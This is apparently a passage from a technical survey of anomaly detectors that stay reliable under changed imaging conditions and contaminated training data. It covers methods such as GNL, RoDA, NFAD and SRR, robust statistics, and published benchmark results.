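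GNL adds a penalty when the student produces different features for an image and its altered copies. The alterations are hand-picked and exclude shearing and shifting, because these could turn a normal image into an anomaly. This manual choice defines which changes count as nuisances and which as anomalies, a distinction that was otherwise missing.

GNL also corrects each test image as it arrives. It sorts the feature values of the test image and of a random normal training image, then moves each test value part of the way towards the training value of the same rank. This keeps the layout of the image but brings its feature values closer to the training range.

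On MVTec AD with moderate noise, GNL reached an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 90.1% for RD4AD. With reduced contrast, GNL reached 97.5% and RD4AD 94.1%. GNL scored slightly lower on clean images, at 98.0% against 98.6%. In a harder test, both methods were trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits with coloured patterns added. RD4AD's AUROC fell from 98.9% to 58.1%, and GNL's fell from 96.9% to 70.9%.

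The approach assumes that the designer can guess what will change. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GNL's training included an automatic contrast adjustment, which helps explain why GNL did so well on the contrast test.

### Adapting to images from the new conditions

Liao and colleagues' own method, RoDA (Robust Distribution Alignment), makes no such guess. It adapts the detector after the conditions have changed, using a small set of unlabelled images from the new conditions. The detector is a version of PatchCore, which uses a store of normal patches.

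RoDA matches the new patches to the stored ones so that the total distance is as small as possible, then adjusts the network's normalisation layers to shrink the distances between matched patches. If dim light has moved every patch in a similar way, this adjustment moves them back. But some of the new images may contain defects, and matching a defective patch to a stored one trains the network to treat the defect as normal.

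To prevent this, RoDA discards weak matches. The published rule keeps a match if it is the strongest for either the new patch or the stored one. Under that rule every new patch would have a match, but Liao and colleagues report many defective patches without one, so the experiments presumably kept only matches that were the strongest for both. RoDA also adds rotated and otherwise altered copies of the new images, which in one batch reduced the number of matched defective patches from 176 to 61 out of 376.

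The table gives the average AUROC under severe noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes. RoDA and TTAC (an adaptation method designed for classifiers) adapted to 20% of the altered test images, and the results cover the other 80%.

| Detector | MVTec AD | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, no adaptation | 81.1% | 62.3% |
| PatchCore with TTAC | 63.6% | 49.5% |
| GNL | 89.6% | 68.4% |
| RoDA | 91.3% | 71.0% |

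TTAC did worse than no adaptation. Liao and colleagues attribute this to TTAC's simple model of the feature distribution, and note that such methods also align anomalies with normal data. Even RoDA recovered only part of the loss on Real-IAD, where PatchCore scores 90.4% on unaltered images.

RoDA assumes that the adaptation images represent future conditions. Its reported clean scores are identical to PatchCore's, apparently because RoDA was not adapted for that test, so they do not show whether adaptation would hide defects when conditions have not changed.

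*Deep Anomaly Detection and Distribution Shifts*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, adapts detectors to changed conditions through batch normalization, which rescales features using the mean and spread of the current batch. If a new lamp changes a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the batch mean removes the change. The subtraction would also hide a fault that affected every product in the batch equally.

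### Removing nuisance directions

The most explicit methods estimate the directions in which a nuisance shifts an image's features, then remove those directions before computing the anomaly score. This can work even if defects shift the features partly in the same directions.

Suppose features have two coordinates and a normal image under the usual lamp is at the origin. A dim lamp adds $(3,0)$ and a defect adds $(1,1)$. If the score is the distance from the origin, a normal image under the dim lamp scores 3, while a defective one under the usual lamp scores 1.41. Deleting the first coordinate removes part of the defect's signal but makes the ranking perfect, because every normal image then scores 0 and every defective one scores 1. A defect that added $(1,0)$, however, would also score 0 and go undetected.

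Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, estimate the directions from normal images alone. Their program changes the brightness, colour or background of each image and records how its features move. For each of the two kinds of change, photometric and background, it keeps the 16 directions that account for most of the movement. If the columns of $V$ are the resulting 32 directions, at right angles and of length 1, and $r$ is the difference between a patch's features and their reconstruction, the program replaces $r$ with

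$$r' = r - VV^\top r$$

This assumes that the artificial changes resemble the real ones and never resemble defects. The second assumption holds only partly. Depending on the data set and network, the 32 directions contained between 37% and 48% of the squared length of $r$ for defective patches, compared with 4.2% expected for 32 random directions out of 768. The figures for normal patches were similar, so deleting the directions shortened $r$ by similar proportions for both kinds of patch, and on AeBAD-S the contrast between them changed by less than 5%.

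AeBAD-S contains photographs of aircraft engine blades with real changes in background, lighting and viewpoint. Deleting the nuisance directions raised AUROC on this dataset from 86.7% to 91.0%, while PatchCore scored 68.5%. NFAD did worst on new viewpoints (86.0%), which its artificial changes do not cover. It scored 90.6% on unshifted photographs, lower than on those with new backgrounds or lighting, so the groups of photographs differ in difficulty as well as in conditions.

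Deletion did not hide defects overall on standard benchmarks, where AUROC rose from 98.3% to 99.0% on MVTec AD and from 98.2% to 98.9% on VisA. Because these figures are averages, deletion could still have hidden a few defects that lie almost entirely in the deleted directions. To locate defects within an image, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues delete fewer directions, keeping those that vary most from place to place, because full deletion can erase the evidence at the defect.

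*SPARC* (2026) estimates nuisance directions separately for each position in the image, using a few normal images taken after deployment. It needs no artificial changes, but it cannot separate the effects of the new conditions from ordinary differences between normal products, so it removes both.

Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, uses only the test image itself. The method subtracts the nearest stored normal features from each of the image's 256 patches and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix $R$. It then splits $R$ into two parts by solving

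$$\min_{L,S}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|R-L-S\|_F^2 + \lambda_L\|L\|_* + \lambda_S\sum_i \|S_i\|$$

The second term favours an $L$ made of a few patterns that many patches share. The third allows only some patches to have a non-zero row $S_i$. The idea is that a change of lighting affects the whole image in a similar way and ends up in $L$, while a defect affects a few patches and ends up in $S$. The detector then scores the image by the largest rows of $S$.

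Muhamath set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on clean photographs of bottles and then added noise. On the noisy images, the detector that used $R$ flagged every normal bottle, while the one that used $S$ still flagged 5%. Using $S$ instead of $R$ also raised AUROC on AeBAD-S from 67.8% to 72.9%.

But the method also hid real defects. The table shows AUROC before and after the split.

| Test | Using $R$ | Using $S$ |
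|---|---|---|
| AeBAD-S, ablation defects | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| AeBAD-S, fracture defects | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| AeBAD-S, groove defects | 63.3% | 73.8% |
| AeBAD-S, breakdown defects | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Four MVTec AD categories, clean | 98.9% | 91.3% |

Locating defects suffered too. On clean bottle photographs, AUROC for individual pixels fell from 98.2% to 89.6%.

The idea fails because the defects in Muhamath's measurements were at least as easy to describe with a few shared patterns as the noise was, so the split moved part of the defects' signal into $L$. On average, 43 independent patterns accounted for 90% of the squared size of $R$ in images of defective bottles, compared with 48 in noisy images of normal ones. Scoring with a weighted mix of $S$ and $L$ brought clean AUROC on the four MVTec AD categories back to 97.4%, but reduced the result on AeBAD-S to 70.8%.

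## Robustness to contaminated training data

A detector's original training set may include images of defects, as may the images that RoDA adapts to. A detector is robust to contamination if a small share of anomalies or corrupted points in the training data does little harm to its performance. Statisticians used "robust" in this sense decades before anyone studied adversarial examples.

### The mean and the median

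In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a model in which most data come from a clean distribution $\mathbb{P}_*$ and a share $\eta$ comes from an unknown distribution. An unlabelled training set that mixes normal data with anomalies has the same form. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) also describes a stronger adversary, who inspects the finished sample and replaces a share $\eta$ of it with arbitrary points.

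Two standard measures show how an estimate responds. The influence function, due to Frank Hampel, gives the effect of a very small share of contamination at a single point $z$, per unit of contamination:

$$\text{IF}(z) = \lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\eta)\mathbb{P}_* + \eta\,\delta_z\big) - T(\mathbb{P}_*)}{\eta}$$

Here $T$ is the estimate, as a function of the distribution, and $\delta_z$ puts all its probability on $z$. The influence of $z$ on the mean is $z$ minus the mean, which grows without limit as $z$ moves away. Its influence on the median $m$ of data with density $p$ is $1/(2p(m))$ if $z$ is above the median and $-1/(2p(m))$ if it is below, however far away $z$ is.

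If normal inputs are uniformly distributed on $[-1,1]$, their mean and median are both 0. If 4% of the data are at 3, the mean becomes 0.12 and the median 0.042. If those points are at 1,000 instead, the mean becomes 40 and the median is still 0.042.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. The mean of $n$ points has a breakdown point of $1/n$, since corrupting one point is enough. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, because corrupting fewer than half of the points cannot move it beyond the range of the clean data.

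Huber's estimator minimises a loss that is quadratic for points within a distance $k$ of the estimate and linear beyond it. Points within $k$ affect the estimate as they would affect the mean, but the influence of a point beyond $k$ stays fixed however far away it is.

The median is harder to extend to many dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a squared error on the order of $d\eta^2$ in $d$ dimensions, even with plenty of data. Tukey's median reduces this to about $\eta^2$, but computing it is NP-hard. Efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with $d$ appeared only in the past decade. They use the fact that a few corrupted points can shift the mean far only if they also inflate the variance in some direction. The algorithms find such a direction, remove points that are extreme along it and repeat.

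### Why anomaly detectors are exposed

In supervised learning, the closest equivalent to contamination is label noise, or wrongly labelled examples. If a few cat photographs are labelled "dog", thousands of correctly labelled cat photographs provide evidence against the mistake. A one-class detector treats every training example as normal, so each anomaly in the training set is mislabelled, and there are no correctly labelled anomalies to outweigh it.

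Contamination is also hard to avoid. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a 2026 comparison of industrial detectors by Donné, Davis and colleagues, lists incomplete maintenance logs, unnoticed faults and sensor failures among the causes of contamination. In computer security, an attack may already be under way while engineers record "normal" traffic.

Poisoning is deliberate contamination. An attacker might want to make a model worse in general, cause errors on one class, or create a backdoor that lets inputs with a particular feature escape detection later. A detector that tolerates accidental contamination may still fail against poisoning, because an attacker can choose the most harmful points.

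### How a threshold breaks down

Suppose the number line detector keeps its score $|x|$, but a share $\eta$ of its training points lie at 3 or $-3$. The designer, who doesn't know this, still sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. If $\eta$ is below 5%, that percentile falls among the normal scores, at $0.95/(1-\eta)$.

| Training points at $\lvert x\rvert = 3$ | Threshold | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
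|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 5% | 0% |
| 4% | 0.99 | 1% | 0% |
| 6% | 3 | 0% | 100% |

Contamination of 4% happens to help, because it lowers the false alarm rate without hiding any anomalies. Once contamination exceeds 5%, the threshold jumps to 3. The detector flags only scores above the threshold, so it misses every anomaly that scores 3. If the contaminating points scored 1,000, the threshold would be 1,000. The 95th percentile therefore has a breakdown point of 5%, far below the median's.

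The score function is the same in all three rows, so its AUROC and Lipschitz constant both remain 1. A bound on how much the score changes with the input therefore gives no protection against this failure. The certified radius of a normal input at 0.2 even grows from 0.75 to 2.8.

A designer who knew the contamination rate $\eta$ could correct for it. If every anomaly scores above every normal input, the percentile to use is $0.95(1-\eta)$. At 6% contamination, this is the 89.3rd percentile, which restores the threshold of 0.95. But a designer who guessed 20% when the true rate was 6% would use the 76th percentile, and false alarms would rise to 19%.

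The threshold can also be set at 1.9 times the median score. This gives a threshold of 0.95 on clean data, 1.01 at 6% contamination and 1.58 at 40%, so the detector still catches every anomaly. But the factor 1.9 is correct only because normal scores are uniform, so the designer needs to know the shape of the normal score distribution instead of the amount of contamination.

### Before and after the model is fitted

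Blanchet and colleagues separate contamination from distributional robustness by when the data go wrong. Let $\mathbb{P}_*$ be the clean distribution, $\bar{\mathbb{P}}$ the one that produces the training data and $\tilde{\mathbb{P}}$ the one the model meets in use. Robust statistics covers the case

$$\bar{\mathbb{P}} \ne \mathbb{P}_* = \tilde{\mathbb{P}}$$

where contamination comes before the model is fitted and the model will be used on clean data. Distributionally robust optimization covers the case

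$$\bar{\mathbb{P}} = \mathbb{P}_* \ne \tilde{\mathbb{P}}$$

where the training data are sound and conditions change afterwards.

With contamination, the opponent has already acted, and the training set contains evidence of what they did. The designer can look for a plausible clean version of the data and fit the model to that. With a later shift, the opponent acts after seeing the model, so the designer has to prepare for the worst. If $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of possible clean versions of the training data and $\mathcal{U}$ a set of possible future distributions, the two problems are

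$$\min_\theta \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)]$$

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Five readings are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the task is to choose one number $\theta$ with a low average squared distance to them. The usual choice is the mean, 2. Let both sets, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{U}$, contain every distribution that drops one reading and weights the other four equally.

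- To correct for contamination, we drop the reading that fits worst, 10, and the answer is 0.
- To guard against a shift, we assume that an opponent will drop one of the zeros. The answer is then the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 10, which is 2.5.

If the 10 was a recording error, 0 is the better answer. If it came from a rare condition that may become more common, 2.5 is safer. The readings alone don't show which happened. A designer of anomaly detectors has the same difficulty with an unusual training example, which may come from an unnoticed fault or from a rare but legitimate way of running the machine.

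The median is itself an answer to a problem of the first kind. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie, who give each reading $x_i$ a weight $\omega_i$ and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i(\theta - x_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\omega_i} = n^2$$

over both $\theta$ and the weights. For a fixed $\theta$, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances $|\theta - x_i|$, so distant readings count less. Substituting these weights turns the sum into the square of the average distance, and the median minimises that.

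A program can move suspicious points instead of giving them less weight. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the program move data points to wherever they fit the model best, up to a limit on the total transport cost. The cost of a move grows more slowly than its distance, for example as the square root. Moving one point by 9 units then costs 3, while moving nine points by 1 unit each costs 9, so the program moves a few distant points. With squared distance, the single long move would cost 81 and the nine short ones still 9, so the program would shift all the data a little.

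### Treating both problems at once

A factory may train a detector on contaminated data and later change its lighting. In the number-line example, with 6% contamination and a future sensor error of up to 0.5, the designer should first correct the threshold from 3 to 0.95 and then raise it by 0.5 to 1.45. Adding 0.5 to the uncorrected threshold would give 3.5, which is too high to catch the anomalies.

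Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, prove a guarantee for contaminated training data combined with distribution shift. An adversary replaces a share $\eta$ of the training data, and the distribution then shifts by up to $\rho$ in 1-Wasserstein distance from the clean one. The theorem covers models that use the inputs only through a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, with a convex loss that changes by at most $\zeta$ per unit of change in that sum.

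For these models, an existing result turns the worst case over all allowed shifts into a penalty on large weights:

$$\max_{W_1(\mathbb{P}_*, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w, Z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}_*}[\ell(w, Z)] + \rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|$$

This deals with the shift but still requires an average over clean data. The training algorithm therefore replaces the averages in its weight updates with robust estimates that discount suspicious points. With enough data, its worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

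$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|\,\sqrt{\eta}$$

where $w^*$ contains the best weights and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the clean inputs in every direction. Cutting contamination from 4% to 1% halves this bound. Collecting more data with the same contamination rate does not shrink it to zero.

Some earlier methods represent both contamination and shift with a single set of distributions around the contaminated data. Li and colleagues show that, as the allowed shift shrinks to zero, one of these methods comes to focus on the training points with the highest losses, which are often the outliers it should discount.

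The guarantee applies to logistic regression, support vector machines and some kinds of linear regression, but not to deep networks, whose outputs are not functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs.

### How anomalies change what a network learns

In the number line example, only the threshold depends on the training data. A deep detector also learns its anomaly score from that data, so contamination can distort how it ranks points as well as where it sets the threshold.

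An autoencoder learns to reconstruct whatever is in its training set. Suppose normal inputs have two coordinates, the first varying around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the second always 0. Anomalies lie at $(0, 10)$ and $(0, -10)$, in equal numbers. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code, like PCA with one component, keeps only the direction with the greatest variance. With a share $\eta$ of anomalies in the training data, the variance is $1-\eta$ along the first axis and $100\eta$ along the second. The autoencoder chooses the second axis if

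$$100\,\eta > 1 - \eta$$

which happens once contamination exceeds about 1%. It then reconstructs every anomaly perfectly and every normal input badly, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0. A code with two numbers would reconstruct everything perfectly and give an AUROC of 50%.

The squared error causes this sensitivity, as it does for the mean. A few distant points can contribute more to the average loss than all the normal data, and training can then reduce the loss more by reconstructing those points than by reconstructing the normal data.

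Deep SVDD also uses a squared distance. On the number line with 4% contamination, the anomalies contribute $0.04 \times 9 = 0.36$ to its average loss and the normal inputs $0.96 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.32$. A network with adjustable weights can therefore lower the loss most by finding features that place the anomalies near the centre, which gives them low scores. Because the centre is a mean, one extreme training input can also move it a long way.

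### Removing suspects and retraining

A natural remedy is to let the detector clean its own training data. SRR (Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat), one of the methods in the industrial comparison by Donné and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train a detector on all the data.
2. Use it to score every training example, and remove a fixed share with the highest scores.
3. Train a new detector on the remaining examples.
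4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, and use the last detector.

SRR works only if the first detector gives most anomalies higher scores than most normal inputs. In the two-coordinate example with 2% contamination, the anomalies have the lowest scores, so SRR would remove normal inputs and make the problem worse.

Removal also discards some normal data. On the number line with 6% contamination, removing the top 10% of scores eliminates every anomaly but also the normal inputs beyond about 0.96. The 95th percentile of the remaining data is 0.91, so the detector raises false alarms on 9% of normal inputs instead of 5%.

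WIRACAD, an earlier method by Donné and colleagues, gives less weight to examples that are hard to reconstruct instead of removing them. USDR trains detectors on many subsets of the data and compares each example's reconstruction error between detectors that trained on it and detectors that did not. An example that a detector can reconstruct only after training on it is probably unusual.

### Experiments with a few labelled anomalies

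The experiments below measure how well the scores separate anomalies from normal inputs, or use labelled data to choose the threshold. The number line detector sets its threshold from contaminated training scores, but none of these experiments does.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (Pang, Shen and van den Hengel, 2019) reports an early test of robustness to contamination. Its detector, DevNet, treats all unlabelled data as normal but also learns from 30 labelled anomalies. Training pulls the scores of unlabelled examples towards the mean of a standard normal distribution and pushes those of labelled anomalies at least five standard deviations above it.

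With 2% contamination, DevNet's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averaged 57.4% over nine datasets, compared with 47.3% for a version of Deep SVDD that used the same labels and 14.0% for isolation forest, an older method that uses no labels. Isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone, and gives high anomaly scores to points that need few splits.

Pang and colleagues then varied contamination from 0% to 20% on eight of the datasets. All the deep detectors got worse as contamination rose, but DevNet's average AUPRC over these levels was 28% higher than that of the modified Deep SVDD. The labels probably explain much of this resilience. Labelled anomalies make up half of every training batch, so even at 20% contamination only about a tenth of the batch has the wrong label. These results therefore don't show how well a detector without labelled anomalies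 would perform when trained on contaminated data.

### Attacks hidden in network traffic

Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, tested eight detectors that were trained without labelled anomalies. They kept the normal training data fixed, added attack records until these made up 5%, 8% or 12% of the training set, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives F1 scores for five of the detectors on KDDCUP, which is more than 20 years old, and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is more recent and contains attacks that resemble normal traffic more closely.

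| Data | Detector | 0% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | Autoencoder | 93.8% | 82.7% | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| KDDCUP | DAGMM | 93.8% | 76.3% | 59.1% | 40.7% |
| KDDCUP | DAE-LR | 94.7% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Autoencoder | 60.2% | 42.2% | 28.3% | 23.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | DAE-LR | 63.0% | 53.1% | 45.3% | 42.0% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | DUAD-LR | 67.5% | 56.5% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
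| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | DSEBM | 32.9% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 31.8% |

DAGMM fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to an autoencoder's codes and errors. It has no way to discount outliers, so attacks in the training data raise the density that it assigns to attacks. DSEBM, which learns an energy function, lost only 1.1 points on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but it performed poorly even with clean training data. DAE-LR and DUAD-LR performed better at 12% contamination than DSEBM did with clean data.

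DAE-LR is an autoencoder by Nkashama and colleagues with an extra term in its loss that pulls the code $z$ of each training example towards a centre $c$:

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z - c\|^2$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. The network learns $c$ during training. In Deep SVDD a free centre would invite collapse, but here a network that gave every input the same code could not reconstruct the data. DUAD-LR adds a step that repeatedly clusters the training data and keeps the clusters with low variance, which are more likely to be normal.

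The evidence for the learned centre is weaker on the newer dataset than the table suggests. DAE-LR's average F1 scores there are identical, at all four contamination levels, to those that *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) reported for an autoencoder that penalised large codes. The earlier paper mentions no learned centre, so the centre may not be the cause of the improvement.

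The 2024 study set each detector's threshold to give the best F1 on a labelled fifth of the test data. A company without labelled attacks could not do this, so its results could be worse. The study also left the attack records unaltered, so it tested accidental contamination, not poisoning with records designed to do harm.

### Trucks, servers and worn machines

Donné and colleagues compared nine methods on four industrial datasets: faults in Scania trucks, faults in server machines, wear in ship engines and wear in bearings. WIRACAD, USDR and SRR all used the same simple autoencoder, so differences in their results come mainly from how they handle contamination.

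In the first experiment, the methods trained on all the unlabelled data, including the inputs used for testing. Compared with the plain autoencoder, SRR raised AUPRC from 41% to 51% on trucks and from 46% to 51% on servers. It lowered AUPRC from 77% to 62% on ship engines, where wear develops gradually and there is no clear boundary between examples to keep and examples to remove. USDR did best on ship engines, at 83%, but reached only 18% on trucks.

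The researchers used labelled data to choose each method's settings, such as the share of examples that SRR removes. A user without labels would have to guess them and might benefit less.

The second experiment increased the contamination rate. The table shows the percentage change in AUPRC on the truck data, relative to the same method trained at the original rate of 1.67%.

| Method | 6.35% | 14.5% | 25.3% | 45.9% |
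|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | −21.0% | −28.6% | −29.8% | −55.4% |
| One-class SVM | −12.4% | −34.6% | −52.0% | −69.1% |
| WIRACAD | −11.9% | −19.4% | −20.2% | −46.8% |
| USDR | −9.4% | −13.8% | −15.9% | −24.9% |
| Isolation forest | −0.8% | −2.5% | −5.9% | −14.3% |
| SRR | −2.4% | −1.7% | +6.8% | +8.5% |

Donné and colleagues raised the anomaly rate from 1.67% to 45.9% by removing normal examples rather than adding anomalies. This discarded about 98% of the normal data, so some of the decline may come from having less data to learn from. That is unlikely to fully explain the autoencoder's decline, because SRR used the same network on the same reduced data and did slightly better than before.

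The ranking changed on the server data. When contamination rose from 4.5% to 61.2%, isolation forest lost 49.5% of its AUPRC, the autoencoder 29.3% and SRR 24.5%. The effect varied widely between machines, and on some the autoencoder hardly got worse.

The spread of the anomalies may explain part of this variation. For each machine, the researchers divided the average distance between normal examples by the average distance between anomalies, so a low ratio means widely scattered anomalies. The autoencoder's performance tended to fall faster with contamination on machines with low ratios. The correlation was 0.40, so the ratio accounts for about 16% of the variation. The truck data, where contamination did more harm, have a low ratio of about 0.12. The ratio does not measure how close the anomalies are to the normal data, which could matter as much.

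Refinement is also slow, because it trains many networks instead of one. On the server data, the plain autoencoder took 42 seconds, SRR 156 and WIRACAD 607.
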